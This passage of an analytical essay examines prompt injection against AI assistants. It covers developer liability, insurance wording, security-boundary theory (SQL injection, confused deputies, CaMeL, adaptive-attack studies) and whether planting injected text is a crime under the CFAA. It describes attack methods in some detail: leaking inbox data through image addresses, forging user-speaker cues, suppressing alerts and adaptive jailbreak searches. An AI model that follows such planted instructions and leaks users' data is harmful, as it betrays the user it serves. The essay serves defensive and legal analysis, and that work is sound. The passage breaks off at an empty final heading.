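Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act instead regulates agents that users authorise to act for them on large online platforms. Senator Warner's office (2026) says that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", which means putting the user's interests first, as a trustee would. DLA Piper (2026) lists the duties in the draft, which include registering with the FTC, reasonably safeguarding users' data and keeping records of what the agent does. An assistant that emails the contents of a user's inbox to a stranger has plainly not served that user, but the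 developer could still argue that its safeguards were reasonable. The records would help a victim find out what happened.

The bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). If a page like the one with the PayPal instructions got an agent to buy something, the user and the seller could still dispute whether the user owed the money.

### Contract terms that shift the risk

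Before any of these laws applies, the parties have usually agreed to a contract written by the developer. Software contracts commonly cap what the vendor has to pay and make the customer responsible for how the product is used. Anthropic's rule on responsibility for agents is an example.

The European directive overrides such terms for claims brought under it. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person, and national law can't cap that liability either. This protects the consumer's claim for her lost photographs. The directive doesn't cover the leak of her emails, so the validity of a term excluding liability for that leak depends on other law.

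Companies further up the supply chain have more freedom to agree on who bears a loss. A manufacturer that buys a component from a small software firm can agree not to try to recover its losses from that firm. The victim can still sue either of them. A start-up that sells an injection filter to the developer of an email assistant might well ask for such a term.

Unlike the directive, the AI LEAD Act would also protect business customers. A developer's contract with a deployer could not waive the deployer's rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm that the AI system causes. Without such a rule, a company that buys an assistant may find that it has agreed to bear almost all the costs of an injection, including those caused by a flaw it couldn't see or fix. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a design firm with six employees probably can't.

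### Whether insurance pays

A company that can't recover its loss from the developer may turn to its insurer. Many cyber policies cover "unauthorized access to a Computer System", and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt injection as an example of a loss for which that wording is open to dispute. In the email case, the insurer could reasonably argue that nobody gained unauthorised access, because the stranger only sent an email and the assistant read the inbox with the employee's permission. The company could also reasonably answer that its data ended up with someone who had no right to them.

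Leung and colleagues call this "silent" exposure, because the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers took a visible position in 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers claimed to offer cover in about 53% of those 461, were silent in 28% and excluded the threat in 20%. The figures come from public material such as product pages, so they describe what insurers advertise, not what they pay. Leung and colleagues treat the share with cover as an upper limit.

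The insurer Coalition says in *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) that concern about prompt injection led it to change its cyber policy, which now defines a "security failure" to include AI-specific events. In another article, Coalition describes a hospital whose chatbot leaks patients' health information after an injection, and warns that traditional policies may not cover all the costs of investigators, lawyers and notifying the patients. Coalition has an obvious interest in saying so, but Leung and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about the policy wording.

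Coalition also distinguishes between a "vector", the route a threat takes, and a "peril", the cause of the loss. If the policy covers a type of fraud, it also covers that fraud when AI is only the route. This resembles Thacker's argument that injection only delivers the attack. On that reasoning, the email leak is a data breach like any other, and a company insured against data breaches should be paid.

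Other insurers have instead moved to exclude losses involving AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers can adopt, introduced exclusions for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" under general liability policies. W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover, and Leung and colleagues matched that exclusion with 39 of their 55 threats. Under wording like this, whether a loss is excluded depends on whether it came through an AI system. The exclusion would not apply if an attacker's email had tricked a human secretary, rather than an AI assistant, into forwarding the same documents.

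Jeziorski (2026) reports in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* that insurers are adding AI exclusions when customers renew cyber, general liability, and errors-and-omissions policies (which cover mistakes in professional services). The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, sometimes by changing a definition, which a customer could easily miss. A developer could lose its cover for customers' claims in the same renewal season that those customers lose cover for their own losses. The design firm would then have a valid complaint against a developer that couldn't afford to pay.

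Leung and colleagues think insurers should look at a system's design before they cover it. An agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out is exposed because someone configured it that way, so its losses are less random than insurers would like. They found no public product that appeared to price this risk directly. But an insurer could make cover conditional on removing one of the three, for example by blocking images from unknown addresses, which would give the developer a financial reason to fix the system before anyone lost data.

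## Whether an injection crosses a security boundary

An insurer whose policy covers "unauthorized access" must decide whether the stranger in the email case got past any barrier. An ordinary break-in gets past an easily identified barrier, such as a password, a file permission, or the separation between a program's commands and its data. Language models lack a dependable version of that separation, as the comparison with SQL injection shows.

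### How a placeholder ends SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs send requests to a database. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) uses the example of a program that looks up a customer's account balance by name. Suppose a careless developer builds the request by placing whatever the customer types between two quotation marks:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'Smith'`

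This works for Smith but fails for O'Brien. The database treats the apostrophe in her name as the closing quotation mark, tries to read the rest of the name as a command, and reports an error. An attacker does the same thing on purpose, but follows the quotation mark with a valid command.

In a parameterised query, the developer writes the command with a placeholder where the name will go:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

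The developer first writes the whole command with a placeholder for the name, then passes in the name separately as a value. An apostrophe in the name can no longer close the quoted text. If an attacker types a command, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds none. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, the database will then always distinguish code from data, whatever the user enters. GitHub notes that some parts of a query can't take a placeholder, so developers have to handle those differently. Where a placeholder can be used, it works without anyone having to recognise an attack.

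### The same flaw without the same repair

Miessler, who counts both SQL injection and prompt injection as vulnerabilities, calls their pattern "identical", because in both cases software treats a user's input as commands. (How criminal law treats SQL injection is a separate matter.)

Thirteen days after Miessler's article, David C warned on the National Cyber Security Centre's blog that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous. He also calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability, but he worries that the comparison will lead people with experience of web security to expect a complete fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by enforcing a distinction that databases already make between commands they carry out and data they store or use. A model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction to enforce. Developers can train a model to favour real instructions or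 mark outside text as data, but David C sees these methods as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them, and it took a decade of leaks to bring better defaults. He thinks prompt injection could cause a similar wave of breaches.

Miessler had already conceded the main point in a note to his article, where he says that prompt injection is "much worse" than SQL injection because human speech has no parameterised query. The comparison with SQL injection describes the flaw well but is a poor way to judge whether anyone can fix it.

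David C's argument from next-token prediction is not quite sufficient, however, because a model that only predicts tokens can still learn distinctions. Ye and colleagues found that models do represent who is speaking, so there is a boundary, but attackers can cross it by forging the cues that models rely on. When the researchers relabelled users' messages as the output of a tool, their classifiers still gave the text an average probability of 76% to 88% of being the user's, depending on the model. Attackers can also state that the text comes from the user, without imitating the user's style. Only 24% of the injection templates in one experiment did this, but they made up all of the top 5% that the model most strongly took for the user's words. The four models in these tests were fairly small, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so these attacks may work less well on larger ones.

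Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a mathematical argument that training can never make this line perfect in models of the usual design. They imagine an observer who sees the model's internal representation of some text and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the best possible observer is wrong with probability

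P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions inside the model and 1 if they never overlap. A TV of 0.98 would leave one wrong guess in a hundred. For single words, the overlap is certain, because "send" starts out with the same representation in a developer's instruction as in a stranger's email. But for the later stages, where the model has taken the context into account, Pant and colleagues assume that the two overlap. That is close to assuming the point in dispute.

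Pant and colleagues also define security in an unusual way. They require a model's decisions, such as whether to use a tool or refuse a request, to stay the same when someone re-encodes a text without changing its meaning. A model that followed anyone's instructions, however they were encoded, would meet this definition. They treat the property as a minimum and argue that no finite amount of training can guarantee even that. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises that training will prevent every injection. The proof doesn't show how often injections will succeed, and it doesn't cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately or leave decisions about tools to other software.

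### The confused deputy

David C prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has privileges and mistakenly uses them for someone who lacks them. The term comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to the directory that held the billing records, because the compiler also recorded usage statistics there. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

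In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to keep them apart. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files. His solution is a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Customers would hand the compiler a capability for their own output file instead of typing a name. Since they would have no capability for the billing file, they couldn't send the output there.

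This works because the compiler writes statistics in one part of its code and debugging output in another, so a programmer can give each the right authority. An email assistant has no such separation, because the model reads the user's request and the stranger's note together and writes one reply. If the reply contains an image address, the developer can't reliably tell whether the request or the note caused it, so can't decide whose authority should apply. David C therefore thinks developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only limit the damage from this one.

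Capabilities can still restrict what an agent does outside the model. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes permissions tied to a purpose and proves that they contain several kinds of attack, including sending data to an outside destination the user hasn't authorised. It also proves that if an agent may send to a destination that outsiders can observe, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what it sends can prevent a leak. For example, a user might allow the assistant to answer the stranger's email. The stranger could then ask for a secret in the reply, and the permission to reply would cover sending it.

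*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy more narrowly. It applies the term when an authenticated user lacks a permission that the agent has, as when an employee asks an assistant for everyone's salaries. The email leak wouldn't qualify, because the user is allowed to read her own inbox, and the stranger, who lacks permission, isn't a user of the assistant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) has a description that fits the email leak better. It calls prompt injection a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content acts with the user's authority.

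### Moving the boundary to the edge of the application

If the model contains no dependable boundary, a breach is best defined at the edge of the application, where the model's output becomes an action. Surapani and colleagues propose checking every action there. Besides confirming that the agent has a valid password or token, the check must establish that the right person authorised the action for this task and that the text behind the action was allowed to trigger it. By this standard, the email leak is a breach, because the user allowed the assistant to read her inbox and show her a summary, but it caused her browser to send her mail to a stranger's server.

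*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes the idea more exact by comparing an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys outside text. The agent is "relatively secure" if it reveals nothing about the user's data to an attacker that the twin wouldn't also reveal.

In Dongol's example, Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker instead instructs the assistant to send the calendar, and it does. Dongol doesn't count this as a leak, because the attacker could have had the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the attacker also gets the assistant to include a password-reset code, that is a leak, because no email would make the twin reveal the code. The email case is a leak too, because the email assistant's twin would never put private data in an image address.

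The definition is especially useful because nobody has to find out what happened inside the model to apply it. Dongol also used it in a computer-checked proof that an application can prevent leaks through injected actions if it permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. Withdrawing the tools after the agent has read the email but before it looks up a secret is too late, because the agent's memory may already contain private data. The proof assumes that each injection triggers one action, and it covers what the attacker receives but not the exact timing.

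If Alice approves "the next email", an injected instruction can cause the AI system to send a different email from the one she intended. Thacker's suggestion of requiring approval for outgoing mail therefore works only if the user approves the exact text of each email.

These precautions limit what an assistant can do. For example, an assistant that loses its ability to send mail as soon as it reads a message can't reply. Dongol also points out that an application that refuses every action would pass the test. The test doesn't apply to agents that choose each step as they go, because they have no fixed plan for a twin to follow.

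A more serious gap is that Dongol considers only leaks. No private data reaches anyone if the stranger gets the assistant to leave the bank's fraud warning out of a summary, or if an intruder stops Thacker's log reviewer from raising an alert. Even a broader test based on permitted actions would have trouble with these cases, since the software is allowed to write a summary and to raise no alert. Someone who defines a breach at the edge of the application must either say that these injections cross no boundary or add a rule about who may influence the output. Adding a rule seems better, because the summary the bank's customer receives has clearly lost integrity.

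### How defences fared against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. Some of the defences were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection. In the automated attacks, a program proposed a text, measured how well it worked and used the result to propose a better one. The study also included a competition with more than 500 human participants.

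The original reports on most of the defences gave attack success rates near zero, but most of the defences let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks. Two of them try to keep the model following the user's request, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the request after the outside text. Known attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate was 2% for known attacks and 96% for adaptive ones. Of four separate detectors that screen text for injections, three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%. In a comparison between people and an automated search, the search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios and the people, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

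These attackers had advantages that the stranger in the email case lacks. They had plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on detectors had access to the detector's confidence. The 100% figure means that somebody found a way through each time, which is weak evidence about an average attacker's chances. But a security boundary should hold against people who know how it works and keep trying. Unlike a placeholder in a database query, these defences did not hold against such people.

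Ye and colleagues think fixed tests overstate how well models resist attacks because models learn to recognise familiar attacks without learning to tell who is speaking. In their experiments with forged reasoning, an absurd argument written in the model's own style succeeded about as often as a plausible one (60% against 63%). When they kept the argument but removed the style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

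Models have improved since then, but repeated attempts still make an attack more likely to succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. In programming tasks, adaptive attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Later Claude models did much better in the tests Willison recorded. But the 6,000 failed emails in one of those tests are still statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in 2,000, assuming the attempts were independent. Attackers who learn from their failures could succeed more often.

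### Limiting what the agent can do

David C recommends using ordinary software to restrict an agent's actions, regardless of what the model has read. He likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that reads someone's text keeps only that person's privileges. A model reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to the inbox than the stranger does.

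Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action:

- Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- Plan then execute: the model decides on its actions before it reads any outside text.
- Map-reduce: a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no.
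- Dual model: one model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and can do nothing else.
- Code then execute: the model writes a program for the task, and ordinary software runs it.
- Context minimisation: the application removes the user's request from the prompt once it has served its purpose, in case it contains an injection.

These designs protect different things. Suppose the email assistant plans to read the inbox, write a summary and display it. The stranger can't add a step to that plan, but can still influence what the summary contains, including an image address with private data in it. The developer would still have to block the image. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the general problem with an example in which an assistant sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message.

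A version of map-reduce in which a separate model summarised each email and ordinary software listed the summaries would help more, because the model reading the stranger's note would have no other mail to leak. But the result would be less useful to the user, since no model could connect three messages about the same meeting.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss such trade-offs without measuring them. Figures exist for CaMeL, a code-then-execute system built by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. It records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and ordinary software checks these records before the agent uses a tool. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, with no successful injection of the kinds it was designed to stop. An undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three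 times as much model input and output, which makes it more expensive to run, and its developers showed that data could still leak through side channels (indirect signs of what the program is doing).

Progent, another system, checks each use of a tool against a set of rules. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test on a small open model, where the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack to get around Progent's rules, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. An attack designed for a particular defence should do at least as well as a general one, so this attack may have been weak, and Narisetty and colleagues are rightly cautious about the result. Nobody has yet attacked this whole group of systems as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues attacked the earlier defences.

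### When the same sentence is a command and when it is not

Whether a check at the edge of the application should block an instruction depends on what the user wanted. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asks for a summary of the document, the sentence is part of the content to summarize, and sending anything would be a breach. If the user has told the agent to do whatever the document says, sending the report is part of the job. Who makes a request can also matter. A request for details of a company's stock-market launch may be normal from a colleague and an attack from anyone else.

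Chang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, classify injections along nine dimensions that take account of the user's task and the system. This is how the email leak would come out:

| Dimension | What it records | The email leak |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Whether the system trusts the source | Untrusted |
| Fragmentation | Whether the attack is in one text or several | One text |
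| Visibility | Whether the user can see the injection | Visible if she opens the email |
| Interpretability | Whether a reader can understand it without decoding | Yes |
| Conditionality | Whether it waits for a condition | Yes, a request for a summary |
| Agent state | Whether it seeks a lasting change to the agent | No |
| Topic relation | Whether it concerns the user's task | Yes, it alters the summary |
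| Intended effect | Whether it changes the agent's actions or only their content | Only the content |
| Task completion | Whether the user's task still gets done | Yes |

The last two rows show why this leak is hard to catch. Chang and colleagues note that an injection that changes only content and leaves the user's task intact gets past checks on the agent's actions and on whether it completed the task. In the version where the assistant mails the summary to the stranger, the injection adds an action that a check could block.

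Chang and colleagues tested how much such differences matter by having a model rewrite 40 AgentDojo attacks so that each waited for a condition, concerned the user's task and changed only content. Without any added defence, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 original attacks, but seven of the rewritten ones succeeded (17.5%). With CaMeL, one succeeded (2.5%), but the agent completed 11 of the 40 tasks (27.5%). With PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injected instructions, three succeeded (7.5%) and the agent completed 36 tasks (90%).

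The difference between one successful attack and three, out of 40, could easily be chance, and nobody adapted these attacks to the defences. PromptArmor's good result may not last, because it works by recognising attacks, the approach that failed against determined attackers in 2025. CaMeL's low completion rate is harder to dismiss. It is much worse than the 77% in the earlier test, though the model and tasks were different, and many companies will switch off a boundary that stops the assistant from doing most of its work.

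The nine dimensions also show why a single success rate establishes little. Chang and colleagues checked nine sets of tests for every pairing of two properties, such as an injection that is hidden and also waits for a condition. Of the 144 possible pairings, 19 appeared in none of the tests. A vendor can therefore truthfully report that its product stopped every injection in a large test and still have no evidence about the kind its customers will face.

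Nobody can tell from the text alone whether an injection is a breach, because the label depends on the user's request, the source of the text and what the application allows. In SQL injection, the developer decides in advance which part of a query is data, whereas the user of an assistant decides this while using it, in ordinary language, and may not be clear about it. Someone who asks an assistant to "deal with" her unread mail has authorised some of what strangers ask for, but probably not all of it. A false total on an invoice can also mislead an assistant without telling it to do anything.

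### What would settle the question

Miessler's comparison would be complete if someone built a model that enforces the separation, for example by processing trusted and untrusted text along different paths. Pant and colleagues list such designs among those their proof doesn't cover. The model would have to remain useful and withstand attackers who know its design, including people as persistent as those in Nasr and colleagues' competition. Its builders would also have to explain why the design works, as anyone can explain why a placeholder works. Prompt injection would then be an ordinary vulnerability with a known fix, and companies would have little excuse for continuing to sell the old design.

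David C's position would be much stronger if someone proved that no model can both follow a document's instructions when the user wants it to and reliably ignore them when the user doesn't. Pant and colleagues have not proved this, because a model with separate paths might let the user mark a document as trusted for a particular task.

The boundary at the edge of the application needs a different test, in which independent attackers study CaMeL and similar systems, adapt their attacks to them, and report both the attacks that succeeded and the tasks the agents completed. If the only successful attacks changed the content of permitted actions, it would be sound to define unauthorised actions at that boundary, but altered summaries and silenced alerts would need a separate rule. If attackers could also make the agents take actions that the rules forbid, the fault would be in ordinary software,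 which developers know how to repair.

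## Whether planting the text is a computer crime

To convict someone of hacking, a prosecutor must prove that a particular person's conduct meets every element of a crime defined by statute. Showing that data crossed an application's boundary isn't enough. In the United States, the statute is usually the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. It fits the email case awkwardly because the stranger only sent a message and ran a server, while the victim's own software carried out the other steps.

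### Obtaining information and causing damage

Two offences in the CFAA matter most for prompt injection. The official text, govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, sets out the first in subsection (a)(2)(C). A person commits it by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer", which in practice means any computer connected to the internet. People exceed authorised access if they have permission to use a computer but use it to obtain or alter information they aren't entitled to obtain or alter in that way. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for financial gain, was furthering another crime, or took information worth more than $5,000.

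The second offence, in subsection (a)(5)(A), is knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and, by doing so, intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorisation. The offender doesn't have to access anything. The maximum sentence is normally ten years if the offence causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year or damage to ten or more computers.

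"Damage" means an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. It does not cover confidentiality, the third property in most definitions of a security breach. The stranger who copies the user's emails and leaves the originals intact has therefore probably not caused damage.

Two related offences, (a)(5)(B) and (C), cover people who cause damage after accessing a computer without authorisation, but not people who only exceed the access they have. Attempts are also crimes under the CFAA, so if the email leak is an offence, sending a similar email that the model ignored could be an attempted offence.

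### Gates up or down

The leading case on the first offence is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000 from a man who was working with the FBI. His department's rules allowed searches only for police work, and a jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access.

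The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Barrett's majority opinion gave the example of an employee who is allowed to open Folder Y but not Folder X. The employee doesn't commit this offence by opening Folder Y for a forbidden purpose, such as drafting a résumé to send to a competitor, but does commit it by taking information from Folder X. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", because a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular area within it. Van Buren was allowed to enter the system he used, so he had not committed the offence. Barrett wrote that, on the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer could be a criminal.

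In a footnote, the *Van Buren* majority left open whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too. The question matters to AI companies because their terms forbid people from getting around safeguards. If only technical barriers count, breaking those terms is not in itself a computer crime, though the company could respond itself or perhaps sue. If contracts count too, a company could argue that its terms had closed part of the system, although *Van Buren* rules out basing the offence on a user's improper purpose alone.

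### Kilovaty's case for treating it as hacking

In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues that a user who deliberately gets around a model's content restrictions commits the first offence. He is mainly concerned with jailbreaks, such as prompts that produce malware or bomb-making instructions. He reasons that the code separating permitted from forbidden content is a gate, that the user has gone through it while it was closed, and that the model's answer is the information obtained.

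Intent is the easiest part of his argument to establish. In one of his examples, a model refuses to write a social media post encouraging drunk driving. It complies once researchers add a string of letters and symbols that was designed to defeat its restrictions and that nobody would type by accident.

Kilovaty also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers "unauthorized and illegal" under the CFAA. Kilovaty writes that both techniques make a system do something its code normally prevents. The comparison works well for the customer-service chatbot that one customer tricks into revealing another's order. The order is stored in a database, and the customer who tricks the chatbot has no right to see it, so it is like a file in the off-limits Folder X.

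It works badly for a phishing email that the model writes on request. The email didn't exist until the user asked for it, so it wasn't in any folder. Kilovaty thinks it makes little difference whether a computer stores information or generates it. But the Supreme Court described exceeding authorised access as obtaining information "located in particular areas of the computer", which suggests the difference could decide the case.

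A model's restrictions may also be too weak to count as a gate. Kilovaty cites Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump", and admits that it is hard to apply to AI. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers got past published defences easily, which makes many of these restrictions look like speed bumps. A prosecutor could reply that picking a weak lock is still burglary. That is a fair point about someone who sets out to defeat a safeguard, but people also need to know in advance what is criminal, and the strength of a model's restrictions can change with each round of training.

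Kilovaty recognises these problems and suggests the law may need to give more weight to intent and the kind of content produced. In his later article *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), he proposes ways to limit prosecution to serious cases. The CFAA is poorly suited to this because it grades the offence partly by the value of the information and not by how dangerous it is. If a jailbreak should be criminal because the content is dangerous, a law about that content would work better than a law about access.

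### What counts as an "area" of a model

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 paper by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, covers more kinds of injection and is more cautious. It finds a reasonable case that many injections violate the CFAA, but not a certain one. The answer depends on whether the attacker was allowed to use the system, whether the injection leaked information or did damage, and whether it was direct or indirect:

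| Type of injection | Obtaining information, (a)(2)(C) | Damage by transmission, (a)(5)(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct leak, attacker has no access rights | Almost certainly an offence | Unlikely, since a leak isn't damage |
| Direct leak, attacker is an authorised user | Uncertain, depends on the "areas" of the system | Unlikely, since a leak isn't damage |
| Indirect leak | Less likely, since an innocent user does the accessing | Unlikely, since a leak isn't damage |
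| Direct injection that does damage | Uncertain for authorised users, and only if they also obtain information | Probably an offence if it disrupts the service or affects other users |
| Indirect injection that does damage | Uncertain, since an innocent user may do the accessing | Possible, but it is unclear who transmitted the text |

The first result has little to do with prompt injection, because someone who gets past a login page without permission and obtains information has committed the offence whatever prompt they use.

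Most people who attack a public chatbot are authorised users, so the second result matters more. Suppose a user who is allowed to type into the prompt box gets a chatbot to reveal confidential text from its training data. Albert and colleagues ask whether the system prompt and the underlying model are separate areas that the user was not allowed to enter, and they find support in *Van Buren* for two answers.

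In some passages, the Supreme Court treats access as entry, and the user never went beyond the prompt box. Albert and colleagues compare the user to a thief who tricks someone into revealing a secret through a closed door. The thief has done something wrong but hasn't entered the house. In other passages, the Court refers to obtaining information from an off-limits area, which a user could arguably do from the prompt box. On that reading, even getting around a simple content filter might count as unauthorized access.

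Albert and colleagues also conclude that treating a model as just a powerful database with no separate areas would widen liability. That seems backwards, because if the whole model is one area and the user is allowed to use it, no gate inside it is closed to them.

Areas are easier to identify in the application around the model than in the model itself. A private GitLab issue and another customer's order each have access permissions that predate the chatbot. A system prompt is harder to classify because the application puts it in the same text as the user's message, and often only an instruction to the model keeps it secret. A court could reasonably find that extracting a private issue is an offence but extracting a system prompt is not.

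*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), by Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, concluded that a user who fools an image classifier with altered pictures is unlikely to be liable, because the user bypasses no barrier and the system only gives a wrong answer. Three of the four people who wrote it later wrote the 2024 paper, which reached a different conclusion. The two conclusions are compatible because a chatbot can repeat confidential text, while an image classifier that mislabels an X-ray reveals no secret.

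Albert and colleagues cite a case about damage in which a union's campaign of calls and emails disrupted a building company's phone and email systems. The appeals court held that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system or makes it harder for the owner to use. An injection that stops an assistant from working for other people would probably qualify, and one that corrupts what the assistant tells them might too.

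It is less certain that an English sentence counts as "a program, information, code, or command". One court described these as things "that can be sent to a computer to make it do something", which fits a prompt injection. But in 2008, when Boston's transit authority tried to stop students from giving a talk about riding the subway for free, the judge thought "information" had a more technical meaning in this list. The case settled without a written opinion on the point.

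Albert and colleagues add that punishing someone for a plain-language prompt could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. This defence seems weak for the stranger in the email case, who wrote the note to operate software rather than to communicate with a person. It would be stronger for someone who published an example of an injection in an article.

### The planter who passes no gate

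Kilovaty's argument concerns the person typing the prompt. Khanna argues that the CFAA has a gap when someone instead plants text for another person's agent to read. The planter writes the instruction in their own email or web page, which the agent is allowed to read, and the agent then uses permissions its user gave it. Under a strict reading of *Van Buren*, the attack can therefore succeed without anyone exceeding their authorised access. The agent's state of mind also cannot supply the intent that the statute requires.

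Khanna sees a similar difficulty with the damage offence. The planter knowingly puts text on a page, but whether they knowingly cause a transmission to the victim's computer depends on what the agent does.

Khanna would close the gap by extending "exceeds authorized access" to cases in which someone compels an authorised system to act outside the user's objectives. This focuses on what the agent does, so Congress would still need to specify that the offender is the person who planted the text. The proposal could also cover too many people. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of injections on public web pages, placed there to protect content or expose bots. A site owner who tells visiting AI systems not to copy a page may be frustrating some user's objectives, but that shouldn't be a crime. An amendment would need to require intent to obtain information or cause harm.

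The gap may also be smaller than Khanna thinks. Albert and colleagues suggest that a court could treat the innocent user as a mere conduit for the attacker, though they call this theory novel and are unsure a court would accept it. The theory has some support in a general federal rule, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), which makes a person who wilfully causes an act punishable as if they had committed it, provided that the act would have been a crime if they had done it directly. The stranger could not lawfully have opened the user's inbox and copied her mail, so getting her assistant to do it looks like the kind of case the rule is meant to cover.

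### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, a federal appeals court considered who "accesses" a website when an AI agent visits it. The case didn't involve prompt injection. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's store, and sued the company in November 2025.

A district judge ruled for Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to stop. According to Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform*, the judge relied on a 2016 case that allowed Facebook to shut out a company even though Facebook's users had given that company their passwords. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

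The Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order on 4 August. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the outcome depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers with Perplexity's help. Their opinion described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

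The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI assistant. In September, the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The ruling seems at first to support Khanna's argument. If the person using an assistant is the one who accesses the computer, then the user in the email case accessed her own inbox, which she had a right to do. The stranger's server never connected to her inbox.

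But the ruling could also help a prosecutor. If the assistant is only a tool, the court has to decide who was using it, and the stranger was arguably using it while it carried out the stranger's instructions. The judges left open whether a company with more control over an assistant could itself be gaining entry. The cases also differ because Perplexity's users had asked for what the assistant did, while the user in the email case never asked for her mail to be sent to a stranger.

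California's computer crime law, which Amazon also invoked, can apply to people who knowingly cause unauthorised access as well as to those who carry it out. Amazon's claim under that law failed for the same reason as its federal claim, but the California law's wording fits the stranger's conduct better than the CFAA's does.

### The email leak, element by element

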